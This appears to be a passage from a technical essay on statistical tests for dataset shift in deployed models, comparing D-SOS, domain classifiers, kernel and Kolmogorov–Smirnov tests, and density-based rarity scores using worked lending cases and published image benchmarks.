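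That defence is awkward, because a few observations from an unfamiliar component are Case D on a smaller scale. The formula for T shows why D-SOS has trouble detecting them. With 1,600 observations in each sample, a 1% share of such observations can raise T by at most 0.0025, or three-quarters of a standard deviation, even if the score identifies all of them perfectly. Someone worried about the first forged loan applications would want a more sensitive test.

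These simulations also measured only the power to detect differences. They involved no predictive model, so none of the shifts was harmful or benign in terms of risk. If the same shifts were harmless, a test that detected more of them would also raise more unnecessary alarms. Evidence that D-SOS ignores benign shifts has to come from other scores and other data.

### Does D-SOS ignore negligible shifts?

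The title of Kamulete's 2022 paper describes D-SOS as a test for "non-negligible" adverse shifts. D-SOS raises no alarm when scores fall and gives little weight to differences among low scores, but neither property means that it ignores small changes for the worse.

The reason is the way D-SOS sets its rejection threshold. All versions of the p-value compare T with its distribution when nothing has changed, which is centred on 1/12 and narrows as samples grow. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm when

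T > 1/12 + 1.645 · √((1/112) · (1/n_new + 1/n_ref)).

The next table gives this threshold for samples of equal size, along with the share of new observations that would have to score above the whole reference sample to trigger an alarm half the time. The last column applies the trivial income change from the first section, a rise of one-fiftieth of a standard deviation, to a normally distributed score.

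| Observations in each sample | Alarm when T exceeds | Share of top scorers for an even chance of an alarm | Chance of an alarm over the trivial rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.0903 | 2.8% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.0855 | 0.88% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 0.0840 | 0.28% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0836 | 0.09% | practically 100% |

D-SOS does no better here than the standard test of equal averages, except that it is slightly more sensitive in small samples (11% against 7% with 1,000 observations), because a one-sided test does not reserve half of its allowed false-alarm rate for improvements. With 100,000 observations, a new class that makes up 0.28% of applicants triggers the alarm half of the time. If the model misclassifies every applicant in that class, its error rate rises from 14.8% to 15.0%.

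*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) traces the same problem in other tests to the null hypothesis of exact equality. D-SOS avoids this problem only when the scores shift in the harmless direction. A true value of T even slightly above 1/12 eventually triggers an alarm.

An example in the documentation of samesame, Kamulete's later Python package, demonstrates that D-SOS is one-sided but does not show whether it tolerates small changes. The example draws two samples of 600 scores from the same normal distribution. A two-sided test based on the AUC gives a p-value of 0.036, and D-SOS gives 0.95. The documentation presents this as a minor difference that D-SOS correctly recognises as harmless, but because the distributions are identical, the two-sided result is a false alarm. D-SOS gave a high p-value because the new scores happened to be lower overall. Swapping the samples would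 have changed that p-value to roughly one minus its original value, or about 0.05. A more recent description of samesame is more accurate, since it defines a small p-value as evidence that the new group moved in the direction the user declared to be worse.

### What a margin would change

In non-inferiority trials, medical statisticians define "not substantively worse" by first fixing a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept from, say, a cheaper drug. The trial must then produce enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis that the new drug is worse by at least that margin. The samesame package's reference page for D-SOS, *nit*, describes it as a noninferiority test "with no pre-specified margin", so it lacks the threshold that gives non-inferiority its meaning.

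With δ as the margin on the WAUC scale, three null hypotheses are possible:

| Null hypothesis | What rejecting it establishes | What happens with very little data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change (D-SOS) | The new sample is worse, perhaps trivially | Usually no alarm |
| T ≤ 1/12 + δ | The new sample is worse by more than the margin | Usually no alarm |
| T ≥ 1/12 + δ (non-inferiority) | The new sample is not worse by as much as the margin | Usually no clearance |

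A monitor that should not raise an alarm over trivial changes needs the null hypothesis in the middle row. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a null hypothesis of this kind, as do Zhang and colleagues, with a tolerance on risk in place of δ. A regulator who wants proof that a model still works needs the test in the last row, since either of the other tests can fail to reject simply because there are too few cases.

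This matters in a clinical example from samesame's *Noninferiority Test (D-SOS)*, which compares relief from leg discomfort in 28 patients given one treatment and 42 given a newer one. D-SOS gives a p-value of 0.12, and the guide interprets a large p-value as insufficient evidence of being worse, with "noninferior" in brackets. But the newer treatment did somewhat worse in these data, with average relief of 9.4 points against 10.1 and a T of about 0.11. With so few patients, the alarm threshold is roughly 0.121, so about half the time D-SOS would miss a treatment that pushed 15% of patients to the very top of the discomfort scale. A real non-inferiority test at the 5% level would find the newer treatment non-inferior only if the margin were about 0.065 or more. That margin corresponds to 26% of patients at the top of the scale, which few doctors would accept.

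Adding a margin to a permutation test takes more than moving the threshold. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explains that once the null hypothesis allows the two distributions to differ, their observations are no longer exchangeable, so shuffled samples do not show how the statistic behaves at the edge of the tolerance. The test has to use the distribution of its statistic under a real difference of the permitted size.

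Kamulete's Bayesian version of D-SOS can avoid this problem. The code in *R/bayes-factor.R* keeps every observation in its own sample but gives it a random weight, recomputes T, and repeats this 4,000 times by default. The spread of the results represents the uncertainty about T. The code reports the share of results above a chosen threshold as the probability of an adverse shift, and the corresponding odds as the Bayes factor. With the default threshold of 1/12, the method is nearly the same test as before. In the leg-discomfort example, the Bayesian result converts to a p-value of 0.116, against 0.122 from permutations. But a user can raise the threshold.

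Suppose a bank will tolerate up to 5% of applicants scoring above everything in its reference sample. The formula for T then gives a threshold of 1/12 + 0.05/4, or 0.0958. If the true share is 1% and each sample has 100,000 observations, the permutation test is practically certain to raise an alarm, while the Bayesian version puts the probability of an adverse shift close to zero. In Case D, where the share is 10%, even 1,000 observations in each sample would typically give a probability above 99%. With this threshold, larger samples make the Bayesian result more certain in both cases, without causing a trivial shift to raise an alarm.

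Users have to ask for this tolerance. An earlier samesame interface fixed the Bayesian threshold at the average of the permuted values, and users could not change it. According to samesame's *Shift testing*, the current interface accepts a threshold only when the user also requests the Bayesian output, and it computes the p-value from permutations either way. A team that looks only at the p-value therefore still has a margin of zero.

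Choosing the margin is harder than adding it to the test. Liu and Gandy suggest deriving it from the smallest difference that a test could detect with a given power, but a margin set this way depends more on what can be detected from the data than on what the user can tolerate. Zhou and colleagues propose basing it on the difference between a known pair of datasets. For example, the bank could compute T for two past years across which its model continued to perform well, and raise an alarm only when new data differ from the reference by more than those years differed from each other.

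No margin on T corresponds to a fixed amount of harm. Under the closeness score, when the error rate rises by ten points, T rises by 0.061 in Case A and does not rise in Case C.

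## Scores that measure how easily new data can be told from old

A domain classifier is a model that guesses whether an observation comes from the reference sample or the new one. Kamulete's simulations used its output as the score throughout. It needs neither true labels nor the deployed model, so a bank could run one on the day that new applications arrive. The steps are:

1. Pool the two samples, and mark each observation 0 if it comes from the reference sample and 1 if it is new.
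2. Train an ordinary classifier on half of the pooled data to predict the mark from the inputs.
3. Apply the classifier to the other half. Its estimated probability of a 1 is the domain-classifier score.
4. Check whether new observations score higher than reference observations, or simply whether the classifier guesses the origin more often than chance would allow.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) still called training a classifier to tell two samples apart a "simple but relatively unexplored strategy". The original proposal, according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), trained the classifier on the complete pooled sample and then scored every observation. The version that splits the data and counts correct guesses is simpler, but splitting reduces its power, and using a count reduces it somewhat further because a count can take only whole-number values.

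### Why the ideal score is a density ratio

Let p(x) be the density of the reference inputs and q(x) the density of the new ones. When the two samples are equally large, the best possible classifier outputs

c(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + p(x)),

as *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) explains. If inputs like x are three times as common in the new data as in the old, c(x) is 0.75. The odds, c(x) / (1 − c(x)), are then 3, which is the density ratio q(x)/p(x). The classifier estimates this ratio without estimating either density separately.

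Unequal sample sizes only multiply an ideal classifier's odds that an applicant is new by a known constant. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses this fact to build its test. With 9,000 reference applicants, 1,000 new ones and no shift, the ideal output is 10% for everybody. The constant does not change the order of the scores, which is all that the AUC depends on. However, *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites experiments in which density ratios estimated with real classifiers were severely biased when the sample sizes differed or the two distributions overlapped poorly.

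The density ratio is also the best score for telling the samples apart. Suppose a monitor may flag 5% of reference observations and should catch as many new ones as possible. It should flag observations where q(x)/p(x) is highest, because that catches the most new observations for each reference observation flagged. The same is true for any other percentage. *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) states that a classifier is optimal at every threshold if and only if it is a monotonic function of this ratio, a general result that follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. No other score computed from the same inputs can have a higher AUC.

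### Whatever became more common counts as worse

In Case A, where inputs crowd at the decision boundary, the density ratio is 2 · exp(−1.5x²). It falls as x moves away from 0, so the ideal domain classifier ranks inputs in the same order as the closeness score. In Case B, where inputs spread out, the ratio is ½ · exp(0.375x²). It rises with distance from 0, so the classifier ranks inputs in the same order as the rarity score. The classifier's AUC is 0.705 in both cases, although the error rate rises by 10 points in Case A and falls by 7 in Case B.

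This happens because the score is fitted to the new data. The closeness and rarity scores each fix in advance which direction counts as worse, and that choice can be wrong. With a domain classifier, whichever direction the data moved in counts as worse. An applicant exactly at the decision boundary scores 0.67 in Case A and 0.33 in Case B, although the applicant, the reference sample and the lending model are the same in both cases and only the other new applicants differ.

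The AUCs are equal because Case B is Case A in reverse, measured in different units. Swapping the reference and new samples inverts every density ratio but leaves the ideal AUC unchanged, so a domain classifier can't distinguish a change that does damage from one that repairs it.

The one-sided test in D-SOS does not prevent alarms about harmless shifts when the score is fitted to the new sample, because such a score has no direction in which a shift counts as harmless. With the ideal domain-classifier score, D-SOS raises an alarm in both Case A and Case B, and the alarm is stronger for the improvement.

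In Case C, where labels become noisier, the ratio of input densities is 1 everywhere and the AUC is 0.5. Once labels arrive, the bank could add them to the domain classifier's inputs. The ideal AUC would then be at least 0.55, since scoring each of the lending model's mistakes 1 and everything else 0 achieves 0.55. But the AUC would also exceed 0.5 if the labels became less noisy. In Case D, the ratio is 0.9 for ordinary applicants and enormous for the forgers at x = 4, and the AUC is 0.55.

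In Case A, the ideal classifier guesses the origin correctly 66.1% of the time. With 1,000 held-out observations from each sample, that accuracy is 14.4 standard deviations above chance, compared with 15.9 for the AUC. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) explains that accuracy falls short because a yes-or-no guess discards information about how certain the classifier was. The paper nevertheless proves that, for several classes of distributions, some tests based on accuracy alone need close to the smallest possible number of observations.

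### Kernel, energy and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests

Other tests of equal distributions do not train a classifier, but they share its lack of direction. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two observations are. A Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 · E k(X, Y),

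where X and X′ are random reference observations and Y and Y′ are random new ones. It is zero when observations resemble those from the other sample as much as those from their own.

MMD² is exactly the mean of a score over the new sample minus its mean over the reference sample. The score of a point x is its average similarity to the new data minus its average similarity to the reference data. This score is high where new data are denser than old, so MMD, like the domain classifier, treats whatever became more common as worse. MMD uses a smoothed difference between the two densities, while the domain classifier uses their ratio.

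The energy test replaces similarities with distances and reverses the signs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the share of each sample that lies below a given value and takes the largest gap over all values. The next table gives the exact size of each worked shift under these measures, using a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

| | Change in error rate | AUC of ideal domain classifier | KS distance | MMD² | Energy distance |
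| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A: inputs crowd at the boundary | +10.2 points | 0.705 | 0.161 | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| Case B: inputs spread out | −7.0 points | 0.705 | 0.161 | 0.094 | 0.183 |
| Case C: labels become noisier | +10.2 points | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case D: a new class appears | +8.5 points | 0.55 | 0.100 | 0.016 | 0.069 |

The only beneficial shift is the largest, or ties for the largest, by every measure.

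The KS test handles one feature at a time. With K features, the usual approach is to run K tests and raise an alarm if any p-value falls below 0.05/K (the Bonferroni correction). This misses changes in how features relate to each other. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) tried several tests on artificial data streams in which the features kept their distribution and only their relation to the label changed. All the tests received the features and the label together. The kernel tests detected the change in all five families of streams, but the per-feature KS test detected it in only three.

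Per-feature tests can also react to irrelevant columns. On a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, Pullu and colleagues found that the KS test raised an alarm at every position, whether or not they had injected drift there. They traced this to identifier-like columns combined with their sampling method. A domain classifier has a similar weakness. If a bank leaves the application number among the inputs, the classifier can use it to separate this year's applicants from last year's perfectly, without using any information about their finances.

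### What *Failing Loudly* found

In 2018, Rabanser and colleagues compared many of these tests on images, whose large number of pixels makes direct comparison difficult. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They altered the set of test images by adding noise, by rotating, shifting or enlarging images, by removing examples of one class, or by making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and each test received between 10 and 10,000 images.

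Most of the methods first reduced each image to fewer numbers and then applied a KS or MMD test. One reduction was the output of the label classifier, the model trained to name the digit or object. The table shows how often some of the methods detected the simulated shifts. The MMD tests were run on at most 1,000 images because the computation they need grows quickly with sample size.

| What the test compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
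| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label classifier's probabilities (KS) | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels (KS) | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier's guesses | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Label classifier's final answers (chi-squared) | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Output of an untrained autoencoder (MMD) | 43% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels (MMD) | 28% | 55% | – |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input, more or less at random if it is untrained. The label classifier's probabilities worked best overall, and anyone monitoring a classifier already has them. The domain classifier did badly with small samples, probably because it had only half of the data from which to learn the difference between old and new.

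These percentages measure sensitivity to any change, harmful or not. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate this with COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all around. When the reference images showed the objects from angles between 0° and 175° and the new images from 180° to 355°, their tests detected the shift. The classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the old, so an alarm would have been a benign-shift alarm. When they shuffled the angles, the tests correctly detected no shift.

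Pullu and colleagues reran part of this benchmark. Their detection rates for MMD and for KS tests on raw pixels and random projections differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, which is good evidence that the original figures for those methods are sound. The reproduction did not include the label classifier's probabilities or the domain classifier, so it provides no such evidence for their figures.

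### The representation is part of the score

A test on a reduced version of the data can detect only differences that remain after the reduction. If φ(x) is the reduced input, any score s computed from it is s(φ(x)), which is also a score on x, so choosing φ rules out every score that depends on what φ discards. If the bank keeps only its model's decision, whether x > 0, half of applicants fall on each side in the reference sample, in Case A and in Case B, so the test can detect neither shift. If it keeps the model's probabilities instead, both shifts are easy to detect. The same contrast probably explains much of the gap between the label classifier's probabilities and its final answers in the table above.

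Researchers disagreed about whether these scores can detect adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. They are an extreme harmful shift, because the images look almost unchanged while the error rate can approach 100%. In theory, MMD with a suitable kernel is zero only if two distributions are identical, so enough data should expose any attack. But Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that an MMD test usually failed to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones.

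Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, and the test failed again. They blamed the way the test had been used, because its Gaussian kernel compared raw pixels, which an attack barely changes, and nobody had tuned the kernel's width. They also noted that adversarial images may depend on each other, for instance when an attacker makes several from one photograph, and this dependence invalidates the usual permutation test.

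Gao and colleagues' version of the test compares images by the activity in the second-to-last layer of the classifier under attack, tunes the kernel on part of the data, and replaces permutations with a resampling method that allows for dependence. It detected each of the six kinds of attack they tried more often than the other valid tests did. They also tried to evade the test, as an attacker who knew about it might, by optimising images both to fool the classifier and to keep the test statistic low. Only 61% of these images fooled the classifier, down from 100%, and the test still detected them.

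Both sides were right about the test they ran. The theoretical guarantee applies to unlimited data, but with a few hundred images, the kernel determines which differences are large enough to detect. The reproduction by Pullu and colleagues supports the side that doubted tests on pixels. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, neither KS test detected any of the adversarial shifts, and MMD detected 7% of them.

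Zhou, Tian and colleagues (*USAD*, 2026) argue that MMD measures the wrong thing even with a kernel on the classifier's own features, because it mostly responds to a change in the average features. Adversarial images also change how widely the features spread and how much they fluctuate when random noise is added to the image. They build a test for each of these two changes. In the main experiment, with batches of ten images and each pixel altered by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, the test of spread detected every attacked batch and Gao's test detected 29%. Against an attacker trying to evade it, the test of spread detected 19%, while a combination of both new tests detected 82%.

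### Testing for closeness instead of equality

Sensitive tests of this kind may also react to harmless changes. Zhou and colleagues checked this with CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. The two new tests flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of the 50-image batches from this set as adversarial, compared with the intended 5%. They flagged 100% of the batches that contained adversarial images. When the researchers raised the tests' threshold so that they flagged only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, the tests still caught 99.6% and 99.9% of the adversarial batches.

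They conclude that the statistics separate the two shifts almost perfectly and that the trouble lies in the null hypothesis of exact equality. They recommend closeness testing, in which the null hypothesis is

d(P, Q) ≤ ε,

where d is a distance between the reference distribution P and the new distribution Q, and ε is the margin. If no acceptable pair of datasets is available for setting ε, Zhou and colleagues, in their earlier work on such tests, suggest adding noise to the reference data and measuring the distance at the highest noise level that still seems negligible.

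The CIFAR-10.1 result is weaker than it looks, because the USAD paper calls this shift benign without reporting the classifier's accuracy on it. Recht and colleagues, who assembled the images in 2018, found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for a broad range of models. That drop is minor compared with the effect of an attack that makes most predictions wrong, but a hospital or a bank might not call it benign.

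A tolerance also works only if harmful shifts are larger than harmless ones, which was true in this experiment but not in the worked cases. To avoid an alarm in Case B, ε would have to be at least 0.094 on the MMD² scale, and at that setting the test would also accept Case A (0.061) and Case D (0.016). Zhou and colleagues prefer a rescaled version of MMD, but it puts the three cases in the same order. Closeness testing solves the problem of trivial differences in large samples, but it can't distinguish a change for the worse from a change for the better.

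### What these scores are good for

The strongest argument for these scores is that they require no theory of what might go wrong. A rarity score does not detect that familiar cases have become more common, and an uncertainty score depends on the deployed model's predictions being uncertain for the right inputs. A domain classifier is trained to find any difference between old and new data in the inputs it receives, and its highest-scoring observations show where the difference is.

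Rabanser and colleagues found an example by accident when they tested the original split of MNIST into training and test images, which everyone assumed to be random, and detected a shift. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked as most distinctive were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, and a separate KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shift did not harm the classifier, but nobody had thought to look for it. The same tests could reveal a miscalibrated scanner or a changed default on a loan form. Any unexplained change may be worth investigating for a team that maintains the data, so it is reasonable for that team to use a score that defines "worse" as "different".

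A domain classifier's failure can also be reassuring, because a small shift can raise the error rate only slightly if the labels for familiar inputs have not changed. The rise is at most 2a − 1, where a is the probability that the best possible classifier guesses an input's origin correctly. This limit is 32 percentage points in Case A, where the error rate rose by 10, and 10 points in Case D, where it rose by 8.5. A real classifier may do worse than the best possible one, which makes the calculated limit too low. The limit does not apply in Case C, where the labels did change.

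The ranking can also help a team decide which cases to label. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the observations that the domain classifier most confidently calls new, then checking the deployed model's predictions against those labels. In Case A, these are applicants at the decision boundary, and the model is wrong about nearly half of them. In Case B, they are the most clear-cut applicants, and the model is almost never wrong. A few dozen labels would therefore be enough to tell the two shifts apart, even though their AUCs are identical. In their experiments, this procedure distinguished harmful from harmless shifts with a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as there were observations, though they admit that access to correct labels is a strong assumption. The error rate among the labelled cases does not estimate the overall rate, which is only 25% in Case A. In Case C the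 ranking is arbitrary, so the bank would in effect be labelling applicants at random, and would need enough of them to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 15%.

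## Scores that measure how rare an input is

Rarity scores are high where the reference data are sparse or far away, so "worse" means poorly covered by those data. The usual justification is that a model has had few cases from which to learn what happens there. Because the scores use only the reference data, the bank can fix the rule before deployment and apply it to the first new applicant. A domain classifier needs a new sample to learn from before it can score anyone, and an applicant's score then depends on who else applied.

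### How to measure rarity

The most direct rarity score is the negative log density, −log p(x), where p is the density of the reference data. Since p isn't known exactly, a model has to estimate it. For images, researchers usually use a deep generative model, a neural network that learns a distribution well enough to produce new examples. One type, the normalizing flow, transforms the data into a simple distribution through invertible steps, so the density it assigns to any input is easy to calculate.

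An isolation forest scores how rare an input is without estimating a density. It consists of many random trees. Each tree splits a random sample of the reference data in two at a random value of a randomly chosen input variable, then splits the pieces the same way until every observation is alone. An applicant with an extreme income is usually alone after a few splits, while an applicant similar to many others takes many more. The fewer splits an applicant takes on average across the trees, the higher the score.

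The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation lies from the centre of the data, relative to how widely the data spread in that direction. For images, researchers usually apply it to features, the numbers in a network's second-to-last layer. If h is the feature vector of an input, μ_c the average features of class c and Σ the covariance matrix of the features within classes, the score is

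s(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

the distance to the nearest class. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out that directions with little variance receive the most weight. A departure of one unit adds 1 to the score in a direction with variance 1, and 100 in a direction with variance 0.01.

Reconstruction error is high when a method that compresses reference data well cannot rebuild a new input. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) computes it by keeping only the principal components of the features, the directions in which they vary most, and measuring how much of the feature vector is lost. *DUO* (2026) describes versions that use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. These methods add noise to an image and use the model's error in removing it as the score.

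Typicality scores respond to an oddity of high-dimensional data. If an image consists of 3,072 independent standard normal values, its distance from the centre is almost always close to √3072, or about 55. The density is highest at the centre itself, yet practically no image is ever there. A typicality score therefore penalises densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low:

s(x) = |−log p(x) − H|,

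where H is the entropy of the reference distribution, the average of −log p(x) over it. Li and colleagues object that this depends on which property of the data someone checks. The average of the 3,072 values is almost always close to 0, and by that standard a point at the centre is perfectly typical.

### The worked cases

With a single standard normal input, −log p(x) is x²/2 plus a constant, so it ranks applicants in the same order as |x|. The Mahalanobis distance from a single centre gives the same order, as does the error of a reconstruction that replaces every input with the reference mean. An isolation forest gives nearly the same order.

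Two of the scores behave differently. The average x is 0.71 among cases with label 1 and −0.71 among cases with label 0, so the class-by-class Mahalanobis score is lowest at those two points and higher at the decision boundary between them. The typicality score, |x² − 1|/2, is lowest at distance 1 from the boundary. The table gives the AUC of each score.

| | Change in error rate | Density score | Class-by-class Mahalanobis | Typicality |
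| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A: inputs crowd at the boundary | +10.2 points | 0.295 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Case B: inputs spread out | −7.0 points | 0.705 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Case C: labels become noisier | +10.2 points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Case D: a new class appears | +8.5 points | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The density score has the same AUCs as |x| earlier, so it raises an alarm for the benign shift in Case B and makes Case A look like an improvement. The other two scores raise the same alarm in Case B. In Case A they are only slightly closer to the right answer, because they treat the boundary as somewhat unusual. Like every score that uses only inputs, all three miss Case C. A common form of the typicality test compares the average of −log p(x) over a batch with H. The difference is 0.375 in Case A, 0.75 in Case D and 1.5 in Case B, so the beneficial shift in Case B again looks the most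 serious.

Rarity scores suit shifts like Case D because the bank can notice the forgers without an earlier example of a forgery.

The density score gets Cases A and B wrong because of where the boundary lies. If the model and the labels switched at x = 3 instead of x = 0, the difficult applicants would be in the tail. Crowding at 0 would then lower the error rate, spreading out would raise it, and the density score would get both cases right. A team that uses rarity as a stand-in for error therefore assumes that difficult cases are rare.

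### Why a perfect density model is not enough

Density is flawed even as a measure of rarity. Which of two applicants it ranks as rarer can depend on the scale used to record their data, even when the densities are exactly right. Suppose that applicants' incomes follow a log-normal distribution with a median of $40,000 and that the standard deviation of log income is 0.8. If the bank records income in dollars, the density at $20,000 is about three times the density at $70,000, so the applicant earning $70,000 is rarer. If it records the logarithm of income instead, the density is higher at $70,000, so the applicant earning $20,000 is rarer.

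Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this observation into a general argument:

1. An outlier is an unusual case, such as an odd applicant or object. The input x is only one way of describing that case.
2. An invertible change of description loses no information. With unlimited data, it should therefore not change which cases count as outliers.
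3. An invertible change of description can alter the densities so much that they rank the cases in any order.
4. The density of a case, even when known perfectly, therefore doesn't settle whether it is an outlier.

They support premise 2 by comparison with classification. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone converts the file to another format, and a perfect classifier for one format implies a perfect classifier for the other. Premise 3 follows from the formula for a change of variables. If z = f(x), the density of z is

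p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

Transforming the data lowers the density of regions it stretches and raises the density of those it squeezes. Converting dollars to euros divides every density by the same constant and doesn't change the ranking, but a nonlinear function such as the logarithm can change it because it stretches some regions more than others.

In the worked cases, a change of variable can make the density score uninformative. Let z = Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which is the reference distribution in these cases. An applicant's z is then the share of reference applicants who lie below, so the bank has replaced raw values with percentiles. Because f′(x) equals p_X(x), the two cancel, and the density of z is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. Every applicant gets the same density score, including the forgers at the 99.997th percentile,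 so the AUC is 0.5 in all four cases. Typicality fails in the same way, because every point is perfectly typical of a uniform distribution.

If f is instead chosen so that f′(x) = p_X(x)/(1 + x²), the density in the new coordinates is 1 + x², which is 1 at the decision boundary and 17 at x = 4. The negative log density is now higher for applicants closer to the boundary, which reverses its results for Cases A and B. Le Lan and Dinh prove that the same construction works for any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, and that it only needs to change one coordinate, however many there are.

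Converting all data to a standard form first doesn't help, because with two or more input variables, an invertible function can swap the densities of an ordinary case and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

Ordinary data can have the same problem. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a single dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. A person would notice the white pixels, but a density score flags only the grey ones. The black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many colour values as the white ones, so black and white have the same density.

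The argument applies to density and typicality, and other rarity scores can be less sensitive to how the inputs are expressed. The Mahalanobis distance from a single centre ranks applicants the same way after the change to percentiles, because those farthest from the middle remain farthest. Taking the logarithm of income would still change the ranking.

### Coordinates can carry knowledge

Arguably, premise 2 is too strong. A bank that works with log income treats a rise from $20,000 to $40,000 as mattering as much as one from $40,000 to $80,000. If repayment depends on income in that way, the bank has a reason to prefer the ranking that logarithms produce, and no reason to care that another function would produce a different one.

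Li and colleagues illustrate such a choice with reference data that contain 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A generative model that learns the frequency of each breed will typically make a dog look 100 times as unusual as a cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals. A cruder description that records only "dog" or "cat" suits that purpose better because it discards information about breed.

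The reply is a good defence of using density in well-chosen coordinates. But if the ranking is justified by the bank's knowledge of income, density alone is not enough to justify it, so the original conclusion stands. Le Lan and Dinh themselves recommend using such knowledge openly. They object that researchers rarely justify their choice of coordinates. Pixel values, for example, depend on the camera's tuning and the method used to shrink the image.

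Scoring inputs by density alone amounts to assuming that unusual cases come from a uniform background in whatever coordinates the data arrived in. One way to make the assumption explicit is to score each input by the ratio p_B(x)/p(x), where p_B is a background density that describes where unusual cases are likely to come from. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If p_B is the distribution of the new sample, the ratio is the one that a domain classifier estimates. A rarity score therefore uses an advance guess about where new data will appear instead of the new data themselves.

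When that guess is poor, a better density model can be a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, reference inputs are normal with mean 0, new inputs are normal with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The correct density model peaks at 0 and has an AUC of 0.855. A model that peaks far to the left fits the reference data badly, but it treats larger inputs as rarer and so reaches the highest possible AUC, 0.921.

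### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Researchers saw the problem in experiments before they had a theory of it. Many had expected density models to protect classifiers from unusual inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this by training a normalizing flow on the CIFAR-10 photographs and evaluating it on photographs of house numbers. They measured −log p in bits per pixel value, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

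| Trained on | Unseen images of the same kind | Images of a different kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The flow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar house-number images, by more than one bit per value, or roughly 3,300 bits per image. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Two other types of generative model behaved similarly to the first flow, and averaging five flows made no difference. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a later experiment in which the AUC for house numbers was 0.064, so a monitor using this score would have reported a great improvement.

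Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixels have about the same average and a smaller variance. This is Case A with thousands of inputs, and the density score performs much worse with more inputs. If several independent inputs all move closer to the centre as x does in Case A, the score's AUC falls from 0.295 with one input to 0.2 with two and 0.02 with ten.

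Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general explanation. If P is the distribution the model has learned and Q the distribution of the new data, then

average of −log p over the new data = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. The second is the entropy of the new data, which is low when those data are simple or concentrated. In Case A, the divergence adds 0.32 to the average score, but the entropy is 0.69 lower than in the reference data, so the average falls. Scores that subtract the log density of a second, more general model avoid this because the entropy term cancels.

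A flow trained on clothing never generates a handwritten digit, even though it gives digits a high density. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by distinguishing density from probability. Simple images vary in few ways, so the region they occupy has very little volume, and its total probability is negligible despite the high density. The paper's method therefore accepts an image only if its density is high and the region around it has enough dimensions.

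Other explanations attribute the problem to the model. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) notes that a single bell curve fitted to data with a gap in the middle will peak in that gap. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows trained on images mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same for any smooth picture.

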